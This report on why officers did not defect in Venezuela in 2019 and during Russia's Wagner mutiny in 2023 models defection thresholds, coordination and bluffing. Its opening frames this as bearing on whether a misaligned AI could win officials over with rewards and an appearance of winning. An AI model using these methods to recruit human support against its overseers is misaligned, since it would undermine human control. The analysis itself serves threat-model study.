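# Why officers and officials did not change sides in Venezuela in 2019 and Russia in 2023

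## The two crises and what officers were asked to do

People who try to remove a government usually need some of its armed forces to join them, or at least not to stop them. In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition tried to turn officers against President Nicolás Maduro, but almost none changed sides. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, mutinied and sent a column of fighters towards Moscow, but no Russian general openly joined it. In both cases a challenger (the person or group trying to remove a ruler or force changes on him) confronted an incumbent (the ruler in power when the crisis begins), and the incumbent kept his office. The two crises also bear on the newer question of whether a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could persuade officials to support it by promising them rewards and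 appearing likely to win.

### Venezuela, 2019

Maduro, Hugo Chávez's successor, began a second term on 10 January 2019 after an election that the opposition and many foreign governments did not accept. The National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, declared the presidency vacant, and on 23 January its leader, Juan Guaidó, declared himself acting president. By May, 54 countries had recognised him, including the United States. Recognition abroad did not give him control of the armed forces, and for three months he and his allies urged them to change sides. At dawn on 30 April he appeared near La Carlota, an air base in Caracas, with several dozen men in uniform and called on the rest to join. Security forces broke up the crowds during the day, and that evening Maduro appeared on television with his commanders and declared the attempt defeated. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention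 organisation, reported the next day in *Picking Up the Pieces After Venezuela’s Quashed Uprising* (2019) that only a few low-ranking soldiers had broken with the government.

Leopoldo López, Guaidó's mentor and the country's best-known political prisoner, stood beside him that morning, having just been freed from house arrest by soldiers. The attempt depended on several men inside the government. Vladimir Padrino López was defence minister. Maikel Moreno presided over the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, and the plotters wanted him to issue a ruling that would give the armed forces a legal ground for leaving Maduro. Manuel Cristopher Figuera ran the Bolivarian Intelligence Service, known as SEBIN, and broke openly with Maduro, which makes him an exception to Crisis Group's description. US officials said afterwards that several other senior figures had promised to change sides but had not done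 so. Crisis Group pointed out that the US officials offered no proof, and both Padrino López and Moreno have denied any part in the plot.

### Russia, 2023

President Vladimir Putin's forces in Ukraine included Wagner, which was not part of the Russian army. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict who had made his money in restaurants and catering, founded Wagner in 2014, and its fighters led the long assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Through the first half of 2023 he publicly blamed Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, for ammunition shortages and the deaths of his men. In June the ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it before 1 July, which would have ended his independent command. On the evening of 23 June he accused the ministry of a missile strike on a Wagner camp, which it denied, and announced that he would act.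 By the next morning his men held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don. A Wagner column drove most of the way to Moscow before he turned it round that night. At least thirteen Russian servicemen had died. The Kremlin announced that the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, had negotiated a deal under which Prigozhin would leave for Belarus, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2023* (2023) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank.

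General Sergei Surovikin had acted as a go-between for Prigozhin and the military leadership. When the mutiny began, he appeared in a video urging Wagner's fighters to stop. Anonymous US officials later told the *New York Times* that he had known of the plan in advance. Their account is compatible with the video, and it is unclear from the two what he wanted to happen.

### What an officer could do

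In this report, an officer or official defects when he openly leaves the incumbent's side and helps the challenger. A minister who privately tells the opposition that the president has to go, and then stands next to the president on television, has not defected, whatever he intended. A soldier who deserts and goes home has not defected either, because he has not helped the challenger. So even if the American account of April 2019 is correct, the senior officials who made promises and did not act on them never defected. Cristopher Figuera did, and so did the soldiers who knowingly helped to free López.

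Russian cases are much harder to find. Prigozhin gave his own version on 26 June in an audio message, and the independent Russian news outlet Meduza summarised it in English in Meduza's *We gave a master class* (2023). Two men who had joined him voluntarily from the regular military died on the march, he said. He gave no figure for any who joined and lived. He also claimed that every serviceman who saw the column supported it, but a soldier who waves at a convoy and stays at his post has not helped it in any way that counts as defection. (It is also the sort of thing that the leader of an abandoned mutiny would say.)

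At the other end is active defence of the incumbent, which means acting to stop the challenger, with or without orders. The troops inside La Carlota who fired tear gas at Guaidó's supporters were defending Maduro in this way. So were the Russian aircrews who attacked Wagner's columns, some of whom Wagner shot down, in defending Putin. The Kremlin's *Address to Defence Ministry, National Guard, Federal Security Service, Interior Ministry* (2023) records that three days after the mutiny Putin spoke on a Kremlin square to personnel from five services whose units, in the official wording, had "ensured law and order during the mutiny". The ceremony shows whom the state wished to thank, but it is weak evidence of how much any of them had done.

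An officer can also sit out the crisis, neither helping the challenger nor defending the incumbent. He can keep his battalion in barracks, ask for the order in writing, or not answer the telephone. Outside observers find it difficult to distinguish this from being surprised or having too few men. In his message of 26 June, Prigozhin said that his fighters had blocked and neutralised all the military facilities along their route without killing anyone on the ground. If this is roughly true, some garrisons may have decided not to fight, while others may have found armoured vehicles at the gate before they had decided what to do.

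An officer's words are a poor guide to which course he has taken, and what he does with his men and his authority matters more to the outcome of a crisis. On 23 June Lieutenant General Vladimir Alekseyev, of Russian military intelligence, recorded a video condemning Prigozhin and urging people not to follow his orders. The next day he met Prigozhin in the occupied headquarters in Rostov. When Prigozhin said that he wanted Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Alekseyev replied "You can have them", according to Militarnyi's *PMC Wagner blocks military facilities of Rostov-on-Don after an air attack*. He may have been joking, or being cautious because Wagner's men surrounded the building. He offered no visible resistance, and neither the video nor the remark establishes where his sympathies lay.

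Rulers who distrust their armies try to narrow these options in advance through coup-proofing, which means making it hard for the armed forces to act together against them. They may divide armed men among several services that report separately to the ruler, or set intelligence officers to watch the commanders. The five services on the Kremlin square fit the first description, although a state can have ordinary reasons for keeping its police apart from its army. In *Why Prigozhin’s march on Moscow was not a coup*, Partlett (2023) described a less formal arrangement with a similar effect, in which feuds among Putin's subordinates strengthen him because they make a joint challenge less likely and leave him as the final arbiter. If that is right, the quarrel between Prigozhin and Shoigu was useful to Putin as long as both men let him settle it, which Prigozhin stopped doing in June 2023 when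 he resorted to tanks.

### Two different requests

Guaidó asked Venezuelan officers to recognise him as president instead of Maduro. An officer who agreed was in effect declaring that Maduro, his commander-in-chief, had no right to the office. In return, the opposition offered amnesty from prosecution for past offences, and the United States offered to lift sanctions on individuals who changed sides. Anyone in the armed forces who followed the news could know what Guaidó wanted from them and roughly what they would get for it.

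Prigozhin's stated demand was narrower. *Russian War Report Special Edition* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, tracks his Telegram posts hour by hour. In a half-hour video on the morning of 23 June, he accused the Defence Ministry of having deceived the public and the president about the reasons for invading Ukraine, which cast Putin as a victim. In the afternoon he said Shoigu and Gerasimov should answer for a "genocide" of Russians. At night he announced that "the evil that the country's military leadership is carrying out must be stopped". In Rostov he put the demand to generals in person. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, he told them, "we want to receive the chief of the general staff and Shoigu", and said he would blockade the city and head for Moscow unless the two came.

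Observers at the time mostly believed what Prigozhin said about his target. ISW judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 23, 2023* (2023) that he had apparently launched the rebellion to force a change of leadership in the Defence Ministry, and that he was unlikely to succeed. Partlett, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, went further and denied that the march was a coup attempt. He argued that Prigozhin was losing his leverage, could expect no help from courts that decide political cases in advance, and used force to bargain for his safety while he still had some leverage left. Partlett added that Prigozhin carefully avoided criticising Putin in his public statements.

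Shortly after noon on 24 June, Prigozhin answered a televised address by Putin with an audio message, which Meduza's *The president is sorely mistaken* (2023) translates in full. He said that the president was wrong to speak of betrayal, and that none of his men would surrender at the demand of the president, the security service or anybody else. This was open defiance, but he attacked corruption and bureaucracy and did not call for Putin's removal. Albanian Daily News' *Wagner Group Reacts after Putin Threats* attributes to Wagner a Telegram message warning that Putin had made the wrong choice and that Russia would soon have a new president. If Prigozhin approved it, his aims had grown within a day. But it is unclear who wrote the message, and it fits badly with what he said himself. His later assurance that he never meant to overthrow the government deserves little weight by itself, since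 he gave it after he had turned back and while he still faced a criminal case. The demands he made while he was still advancing are better evidence, and those concerned Shoigu and Gerasimov.

However, officers could soon no longer treat the matter as a dispute between a contractor and a minister. In his address on the morning of 24 June, translated in Meduza's *We’re faced with a betrayal* (2023), Putin called the march treason and armed mutiny, promised "inevitable punishment" for those who had prepared it, and told people who had been drawn into it to stop taking part. Until then, a general might have hoped that Putin would stay neutral or even take Prigozhin's side. Afterwards, anyone who helped Prigozhin get rid of Shoigu was also defying Putin, whether or not Prigozhin had asked them to.

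Prigozhin did not publicly offer officers anything comparable to the Venezuelan terms. The messages that DFRLab quoted contain grievances, boasts about 25,000 men and promises to punish the guilty, but do not mention posts, money or immunity for officers who helped. When he declared the conflict on Telegram, he openly invited anyone interested to join him against the ministry, but no reward for doing so is on record. Residents of Moscow and its surroundings also received telephone calls. A Telegram channel reported that one call played a recording of Prigozhin's appeal about "restoring justice", and that in another an automated voice encouraged the listener to join Wagner when its units moved towards the capital. The Insider's *We'll destroy everything that stands in our way* includes an audio message in which he threatened anyone thinking of resisting, declaring his men ready to do what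 the title describes. He may have promised individual generals something in private, but no offer to officers in general has come to light.

Only the Venezuelan episode really fits the description of a failed appeal to the armed forces. The opposition there asked officers for a particular act on known terms, and nearly all of them declined or let the moment pass. Prigozhin made no public offer of a reward to Russian generals and no public call to depose Putin, so the generals did not refuse either one. Their conduct is better evidence of how officials behave when an armed man seems to be gaining ground and has told them very little about their own future under him, but it hardly shows whether a generous promise would have moved them.

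Prigozhin did not get what he demanded in Rostov, though whether he failed overall is disputed. He had demanded Shoigu and Gerasimov but got neither, and Shoigu remained defence minister until May 2024. Prigozhin also said that he had marched to save Wagner, but within days the authorities announced that it would hand its heavy weapons to the army. Partlett, writing two days after the march, thought it had succeeded because Prigozhin had wanted a deal and got one.

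Inaction by officers also had opposite effects in the two countries. Guaidó had crowds but only a few dozen soldiers, so he needed commanders to act against Maduro. Every commander who stayed in barracks helped keep Maduro in power, and Guaidó's attempt failed. Prigozhin had thousands of armed men with tanks and anti-aircraft weapons. He needed most commanders only to stay out of the way of his drive north, and they did so along much of the road, which let his men advance several hundred kilometres.

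## The choice facing one officer

A commander who did nothing in Caracas, or on the road to Moscow, may have been loyal, frightened, or waiting to see who would win. A simple model helps to separate these motives. It assigns a value to each way the crisis could end for him. From those values we can calculate how sure he must be that the challenger will win before joining makes sense. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Venezuelan or Russian officers. They are useful for showing how much the answer changes when one of them changes.

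### Joining or staying loyal

Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the challenger wins. If he joins and the challenger wins, he gets a reward R, which could be a post, money or freedom from prosecution. If he joins and the challenger loses, he suffers a loss C, which covers prison or death and whatever happens to his family. If he stays loyal and the challenger wins, he suffers a loss L, because the new government may dismiss him or put him on trial. If he stays loyal and the incumbent survives, his life goes on as before, which has a value of zero in the model.

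Joining is then worth pR − (1−p)C on average, and loyalty is worth −pL. Setting the first at least equal to the second and rearranging gives the condition for joining:

p ≥ C/(C+R+L)

If R=10, L=20 and C=100, the threshold is 100/130, or 0.77, so an officer who thinks the challenger has a two-in-three chance of winning still stays loyal. C is by far the largest of the three because a failed defector may lose his life, while a successful one gets a better job.

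Doubling the reward to 20 lowers the threshold only to 0.71. Halving the penalty for failure to 50, perhaps by arranging an escape route and asylum for the family, lowers it to 0.63. The challenger would have to quadruple the reward to 40 to get the same effect from the reward alone.

The effect of an amnesty depends on who can have it. If it covers everyone, including officers who stayed with the incumbent to the end, L falls to zero and the threshold rises to 0.91, since backing the loser no longer costs anything. An amnesty reserved for defectors leaves L where it was and adds to R. A challenger who wants to calm the whole army therefore has a reason to make the offer broad, and by doing so weakens each officer's reason to move. (A broad amnesty may still make officers less willing to fight for the incumbent, which a comparison between joining and loyalty leaves out.)

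### Waiting, and doubting the promise

Officers can also sit out. Suppose that one who joins only after the result is clear still gets a smaller reward, r=5, from a victorious challenger, and loses nothing if the incumbent survives. Waiting is worth pr, which beats loyalty whenever the challenger has any chance at all. Joining now has to beat waiting, and the condition becomes:

p ≥ C/(C+R−r)

With the same numbers, that is 100/105, or about 0.95. A first mover, who defects before it is clear that others will follow, risks the full 100 for an extra 5. *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed*, published in The Garden of Forking Paths by a researcher who has interviewed coup plotters and generals in several countries, describes Russians during Wagner's march as simply waiting to see who would win.

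Suppose an incumbent who survives punishes officers who waited, with a loss of 50. The threshold for joining rather than waiting drops slightly, to 0.91, but waiting now beats loyalty only when p is at least 0.67. Below that, the officer does best to defend the incumbent visibly. In this example, punishing officers who wait mostly turns them back into loyalists.

The challenger can threaten latecomers too. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as a coordination problem within an elite. Capozza argues that undecided members hurry to choose a side because winners purge losers. If a latecomer fares as badly as a loyalist, r becomes −20 and the threshold returns to 0.77. Capozza adds that the threat can be too strong, because a junta that people fear enough is not worth joining. A challenger who promises leniency to everybody gives up the threat.

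So far the officer has believed the challenger's promise. Suppose instead that the challenger keeps it with probability q, and that the officer loses K if he is betrayed. His expected reward is then qR − (1−q)K, which replaces R in the formula. With q=0.5 and K=20, the expected reward is −5, and the threshold for joining rather than staying loyal is 100/115, or 0.87. Because the expected reward is negative, he would join only because staying loyal to the losing side would be worse. If he could also wait and be sure of his 5 afterwards, he would not join early even if he were certain that the challenger would win.

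The officer doubts the challenger's promise because the challenger will have no reason to keep it once it has what it wants. This is known as a commitment problem. In Venezuela, the people making the promises did not yet control the courts or the army that would have had to honour them.

### When the odds depend on other officers

To work out p, an officer has to guess what his colleagues will do, because their choices largely determine who wins. They have to guess what he will do too. This is a coordination problem, in which each person would act if enough others did, but nobody can be sure that they will.

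*Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) argues that whether a coup succeeds depends mainly on which side officers expect to win. Singh rejected two older views, which Orbach (2017) sets out in a review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. The first is that a coup resembles a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh replied that both sides belong to one country and want to govern it, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually give up once they start to lose. The second is that a coup resembles an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with their choice. They said they had backed the side they thought more likely to win, for their own sake and that of the soldiers under them.

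Singh used a game traditionally called "battle of the sexes", as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes. Two players want different things, but each would rather agree with the other than act alone on his own preference. Suppose one battalion commander prefers the incumbent and another prefers the challenger. Each scores 2 if they both join the side he prefers, 1 if they both join the other side, and 0 if they end up on opposite sides. The commander who prefers the incumbent will still join the challenger if he thinks it at least two-thirds likely that his colleague will. Likewise, the one who prefers the challenger will stay loyal if he thinks it at least two-thirds likely that his colleague will. It is stable for both to back the incumbent or for both to back the challenger, and their preferences do not determine which outcome they reach.

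A plotter should therefore try to change what officers expect. Singh calls the method "making a fact", in which plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them (Sutton 2016, reviewing *Seizing Power*). Speaking about Guaidó to the *New York Times*, Singh said that a plotter says "We've already won" instead of asking for the support he needs to win (remarks reproduced by the Kellogg Institute).

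Singh drew on about 300 hours of interviews with participants, case studies from Ghana and the Soviet Union, and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Attempts led by generals had the highest success rate, which he explained by their greater ability to make victory look settled. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 197 of the attempts on his list came from the middle and lower ranks. Its own count runs to 2017 and has 477 attempts, divided by the plotters' political position and not strictly by rank. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and all other officers in 29 per cent.

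The gap is large, but it does not show that expectations caused it. Sutton objected that Singh's statistics rest on only two correlates, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and that generals may succeed because they command more force. Capozza, however, writes in the abstract that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower. Capozza also warns against reading much into the overall success rate of about one half. Plotters wait to move until the prospects justify the risk, so the rate depends more on the odds they will accept than on the strength of the governments they attack.

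The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument, because people came to expect the stronger side to lose. The plotters had the support of the military's top commanders and far more power than Boris Yeltsin's side. But Yeltsin's people persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whom the troops were abandoning. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

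The two crises do not fit Singh's list equally well. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's definition, which requires part of the state's own forces to act with the intention of overthrowing the government. It leaves out mercenary attacks, and also mutinies whose stated goals exclude taking power. Guaidó's attempt fits this definition, but both exclusions probably apply to Prigozhin's march. Re: Russia and Partlett both saw the march as bargaining, and Re: Russia compared it to African mutinies over pay and conditions of service. A Russian general judging whether Prigozhin would win therefore first had to guess what would count as winning.

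### Thresholds and cascades

Singh's officers mostly guess at what others will do. In another family of models, people see what others have done and then decide. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first starts by himself, the second joins him, the third joins the two of them, and eventually all hundred are rioting. But if the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first riots alone. Although the two crowds are almost identical, an observer who saw only the results would wrongly conclude that one was much angrier than the other.

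In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran applied thresholds to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe and added that people under a dictatorship hide what they think. Each person moves from publicly supporting the government to publicly opposing it when the opposition has grown large enough to make the risk acceptable to him. Because private opinions are hidden, nobody knows the thresholds, so neither the government nor its opponents know how close it is to falling.

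The payoff model gives one reason why officers' thresholds differ. An officer whose C is large because his family lives on a military base needs more officers to change sides before he does than one whose family is already abroad. The model also explains why plotters struggle to learn anyone's threshold. As The Garden of Forking Paths points out, a plotter cannot simply ask a general what he would think of toppling the government.

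A cascade needs early defections that others can see, and each must be large enough to bring in the next person. If the officer with a threshold of 1, who would defect once one other person had, is on leave or has just lost his command, the sequence can stop there. It is therefore risky to infer from a failed appeal that officers were content with the incumbent, because the appeal would also fail if most of them were willing to defect second or third but nobody went first.

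### How many defectors are too many

Threshold models take the thresholds as given. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out what officers would do if each reasoned about the others and had slightly different information about the incumbent's strength. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) restates this kind of model for coups.

Let s be the share of officers who must defect to bring the incumbent down. If s is zero or less, he falls whatever they do, and if it is above one, he survives whatever they do. When s is between zero and one, there would be two stable outcomes if everybody knew its exact value. Either all the officers would defect and the incumbent would fall, or none would defect and he would survive. In both cases, no officer would want to change his choice alone.

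Now let each officer have his own slightly inaccurate estimate of s. Each joins if his estimate is below some cut-off. Consider the officer whose estimate falls exactly on it. He cannot tell whether most of his colleagues have seen a little more weakness than he has or a little less. When the estimates are very accurate, every share of joiners from none to all is equally likely from where he stands. The chance that at least a share s will join is then 1−s. He is undecided when that chance equals the threshold from the payoff model, C/(C+R+L), which gives:

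s = (R+L)/(C+R+L)

With the original numbers this is 30/130, or 23 per cent. If the incumbent would fall once a fifth of the officers left him, they all leave and he falls. If it would take a quarter, none of them leave, although all of them would be better off if they all did. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) has the same result in another notation. The regime collapses if its strength is no more than one minus the cost of attacking it, where the cost is measured as a share of what is at stake. If the cost is 0.77, the limit is again 0.23.

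The limit is always one minus the individual threshold, so the earlier cases still apply. The last line assumes that latecomers arrive too late to count towards the share.

| Case | Chance of victory at which one officer joins | Incumbent falls only if the share needed is at or below |
|---|---|---|
| R=10, L=20, C=100 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Reward doubled | 0.71 | 29% |
| Cost of failure halved | 0.63 | 38% |
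| Promise doubted (q=0.5, K=20) | 0.87 | 13% |
| Amnesty open to everyone | 0.91 | 9% |
| Free waiting (r=5) | 0.95 | 5% |

Because Prigozhin had tanks, s was smaller for him than for Guaidó, so the same caution among officers protected Putin less than it protected Maduro.

The 23 per cent is a benchmark, and real officers are much less well informed than the formula requires. When Baker and colleagues fitted the model to coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, they typically estimated the error in private information at about 1.75 times the unexplained variation in regimes' strength. They also cite laboratory tests of the theory. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for its predictions, and Helland and colleagues (2021) found that models of people reasoning just a few steps ahead often fitted behaviour better.

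Wide participation and success do go together in their data. Of the 82 attempts they classed as strong because the records describe popular participation, 71 succeeded. All 198 they classed as weak, because the records describe them as conspiratorial, failed. But a plot that collapses in its first hour will look like a small conspiracy even if many officers were ready to join later, so part of this pattern may come from how coders describe failures.

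### Private assurances and common knowledge

One way around the problem would be to collect promises from officers in advance. Suppose an officer needs three colleagues to act with him and believes each is 90 per cent likely to keep his word. If they decide independently, the chance that all three act is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This is below the 0.77 he requires, so he stays at home.

In practice his position is worse, because each colleague is making the same calculation about him. Even if he knows that a colleague has promised to change sides, the colleague must also know that he knows. Otherwise the colleague will expect him to stay at home, and will stay at home too. They lack common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. If an organiser visits ten generals separately and each makes the promise, only the organiser knows that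 all ten have promised. He can tell each general about the others, but they have only his word for it, and he would say the same if only two had promised.

Public announcements can help officers coordinate in a way that private visits cannot. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh took this part of his argument largely from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. In an interview for GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh said that a broadcast reaches everyone in the military at the same moment, and each listener knows that the others are listening. A message on Twitter spreads over days to a small part of the population, and no commander wants state intelligence to see that he follows the opposition leader. An officer who reads such a message alone learns what the challenger wants but very little about what other officers will do.

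The attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 shows how an officer's choice can depend on what he believes other officers will do. Orbach, a historian of the German resistance, writes that in the early afternoon the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers. But the conspirators did not take the radio stations. Once Goebbels had announced over the radio that Hitler was alive, every officer knew it and knew that the others had heard it too, and even earlier supporters began to desert.

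Taking a television station does not guarantee that a coup will succeed. Turkish plotters occupied one in July 2016 and broadcast their statement, but President Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture or kill, reached the public through an aide's telephone. Orbach concludes that in a country with many channels neither side can silence the other. Together, the plotters' statement and Erdoğan's reply made it common knowledge that a coup was under way but had not yet won. The content of the message also matters. Singh's example, according to The Strategy Bridge, is Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela, which had wide support but a garbled message.

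### Conviction, duty and the interests of the army

Many officers would deny that they calculate in this way, and some of them would be right. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized central Tokyo, and in the first hours their sympathisers among the senior commanders were better placed than their opponents. If officers only did what they expected other officers to do, the undecided ones should have begun to side with the rebels, and Orbach reports signs that some were considering it. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. Officers regarded his authority as divine, and from then on nobody with influence could support the rebels. The order can be described as a public signal that told every officer what the others would do, but it worked as one only because officers believed in the emperor.

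Orbach also objects to Singh's choice of cases. Seven of the eight that Singh studied closely come from Ghana, and his list begins in 1950, which leaves out earlier coups in Europe, China and Japan. Anderson argued that game theory has to start from what a society itself considers legitimate. An officer in a country used to bloodless coups may see one as a routine change of leadership, whereas the 1973 coup in Chile was a complete break with the past.

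Even Ghana offers a counterexample. In 1967, plotters there gained control of outgoing messages, and the confusion discouraged senior officers from resisting, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Singh counted this as support for his theory because the plotters came so close. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, thought it showed loyalty defeating coordination, and hers is the more natural reading of the facts she gives.

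One more term lets the payoff model include conviction. Let d be what joining is worth to the officer in itself, whoever wins. It is positive if he thinks the incumbent is a criminal, and negative if he thinks breaking his oath is wrong. The threshold becomes (C−d)/(C+R+L). With the original numbers, a d of 30 lowers it from 0.77 to 0.54, and a d of −20 raises it to 0.92. If d is below −30, no chance of victory is high enough for him to join, and if it is above 100, he joins even a hopeless cause. But an outsider who cannot measure d can explain any choice afterwards by assuming a suitable value for it.

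Corporate interest, the interest of the armed forces as an institution, is different because officers share it. They want to keep the army's budget and privileges, and they do not want its units to shoot at each other. Albrecht and colleagues point out that senior officers sometimes seize power to stop a civilian government from curtailing the military's influence, as in Thailand in 2006. An officer with that motive asks what the challenger would do to the army, and a personal reward may do little to reassure him. The wish to avoid fighting within the army strengthens Singh's argument, because it gives even officers who care nothing for their own careers a reason to side with whoever seems to have the majority.

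Officers who act on conviction also change the calculation for everybody else. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) has a model in which some people always attack the regime and the rest attack only if they think enough others will. If one officer in ten always defects and the others have the original payoffs, the incumbent can fall when that requires up to 31 per cent of officers to defect, rather than up to 23 per cent. The calculating officers can count on the committed ones, so they need less from each other. If instead one in ten would never defect, that limit falls to 21 per cent. A challenger therefore gains a good deal from a few committed officers, provided that the others know they exist.

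## What Venezuelan officers were promised

Guaidó never had enough committed officers to make the cautious ones feel safe, so he and his American allies tried to change what those officers stood to gain and lose. Between January 2019 and March 2020 they offered amnesty, the return of lost ranks, relief from sanctions and finally a transition in which senior commanders would keep their posts. Under the first three offers, an officer had to act first and trust others to keep their promises later.

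### The amnesty law

By the time Guaidó declared himself president on 23 January 2019, the National Assembly had unanimously approved an amnesty bill on first reading and sent it to committee, according to the Venezuelan newspaper Diario La Región. The bill, *Ley de Amnistía y Garantías Constitucionales para los Militares y Civiles* (2019), has six articles and gives officers who changed sides indirect protection.

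In Article 1 the deputies decreed an amnesty for people already identified as political prisoners, exiles or victims of persecution. It reached back to 1 January 1999, a month before Chávez first took office, and under Article 2 it would end civil, criminal, administrative, disciplinary and tax liability. For soldiers and officials who now helped to defend the constitution, the deputies used the future tense, writing that "these and other guarantees" would follow. Article 3 adds "all constitutional guarantees", which citizens are already supposed to have. The deputies were plainer in the preamble, where they wrote that anyone who acted to restore the constitution should be sure of amnesty. But the operative articles cleared political prisoners at once and left the protection of officers who changed sides for later.

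The bill was also vague about what the colonel had to do. He qualified by helping to restore the constitutional order, which Article 333 of the constitution makes every citizen's duty, but the deputies did not define which acts counted. During the debate Teodoro Campos, a deputy and retired soldier, said the Assembly was not asking anyone to rebel, but wanted soldiers to observe the articles that keep them out of politics. On that reading, a commander who kept his men in barracks might already have qualified, but Guaidó wanted commanders to recognise him as president.

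The bill also had no deadline, so an officer who changed sides at the last moment would have had as good a claim as the first to do so, who had risked far more. In the payoff model, this meant that an officer would lose almost nothing by waiting.

### Which crimes it left out

Article 29 of the Venezuelan constitution forbids amnesty for crimes against humanity, grave human rights violations and war crimes. The deputies mentioned it only in Article 4 of their bill, which deals with people in prison, in exile or under prosecution. Human Rights Watch objected in *Venezuela* (2019) that the bill named no crimes and explained no procedure, and that the limits of Article 29 did not appear to apply to serving officials who abandoned Maduro. José Miguel Vivanco, its Americas director, warned that officials responsible for serious abuses could receive "blanket impunity".

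Members of the Assembly described the bill as stricter than its text. Delsa Solórzano, who presented it, said it complied with Article 29, and another deputy, Adriana Pichardo, said it would give no amnesty to the corrupt or to anyone who had violated human rights. None of the six articles mentions corruption. Vice President Mike Pence described the offer more loosely in May, saying the Assembly had promised amnesty to "anyone who has not committed a war crime", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Pence at the Washington Conference on the Americas*. *A quiénes perdona la Ley de Amnistía militar de Guaidó*, from the Spanish-language site ALnavío, reports that Guaidó did not rule out extending the amnesty to Maduro himself.

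An officer who had taken bribes could therefore read a text that might cover him and then hear a deputy say it would not. An officer accused of torture was in a worse position. The omission that worried Human Rights Watch would probably not have protected him for long, because the constitution overrides statutes, and a later prosecutor could have asked a court to apply Article 29 to the whole law. Venezuela also belongs to the International Criminal Court, which is not bound by national amnesties and whose prosecutor had opened a preliminary examination of the country in February 2018.

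### Who would have applied it

Under Article 5, officers would have requested amnesty from the existing criminal and military courts, and judges who refused to apply the law would have faced punishment under the penal code. In January 2019 those courts answered to Maduro, so the threat against disobedient judges could not be enforced until he had fallen. The deputies also could not print the law in the official gazette, and Article 6 provides for publishing it elsewhere.

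Officers had a recent precedent to go by. The Assembly passed an earlier amnesty law on 29 March 2016, and Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to review it before it took effect. Thirteen days after the law passed, the Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber struck down every article. Brewer-Carías (2016), in *La anulación de la Ley de Amnistía por la Sala Constitucional*, argued that the judges had usurped a power belonging only to the Assembly. He may well have been right, but the ruling still left the people the Assembly had tried to pardon without an amnesty.

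The amnesty could protect an officer who helped Guaidó only if Guaidó succeeded and the new government honored it. This created a commitment problem, because the officer's bargaining power came from his command. Once he had used it to remove Maduro, the new leaders would need him less, while victims and voters would be asking them for trials. Even if Guaidó was sincere, he had also promised free elections, and he could not guarantee that the winners would honor the amnesty.

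The Assembly later tried to protect careers as well. Under an accord described in Diario de Los Andes' *AN ofrece nuevas garantías a militares venezolanos*, officers who abandoned Maduro would keep their ranks and decorations even if he expelled them, and would return to service under a new government. Officers did fear expulsion. On 4 April 2019 Maduro expelled two retired generals who had endorsed Guaidó, and after 30 April he expelled 54 more soldiers along with Cristopher Figuera. But the accord did nothing for an expelled officer while Maduro remained in office. It increased the reward for defecting if Maduro fell, when protection in case he stayed in power would have done more to change a cautious officer's mind.

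### Private talks

Guaidó said the opposition had also discussed the amnesty with officers in secret. In late January John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, described a recent statement that Padrino López had made with generals beside him. Bolton told reporters that nobody there knew "how many of them were already talking to the National Assembly", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bolton*.

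Bolton described contacts but gave no terms. If individual generals received guarantees, these were less secure than the published law, since a politician who breaks a private promise can deny having made it. The opposition could hardly have published the guarantees without exposing the generals who had them. Bolton's remark makes more sense as an attempt to persuade undecided officers that their colleagues were already changing sides, a kind of bluff that Singh recommends to plotters. It also gave Maduro reason to look for traitors among the men in the photograph.

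### Relief from American sanctions

The United States could also offer relief from its own sanctions. When the Treasury sanctions a foreign official, it freezes any assets he has within American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with him, and foreign banks often refuse him too. On 6 February 2019 Bolton wrote on Twitter that Washington "will consider sanctions off-ramps" for any senior officer who stood for democracy and recognised Guaidó. He added that officers who did not would be shut out of the international financial system completely.

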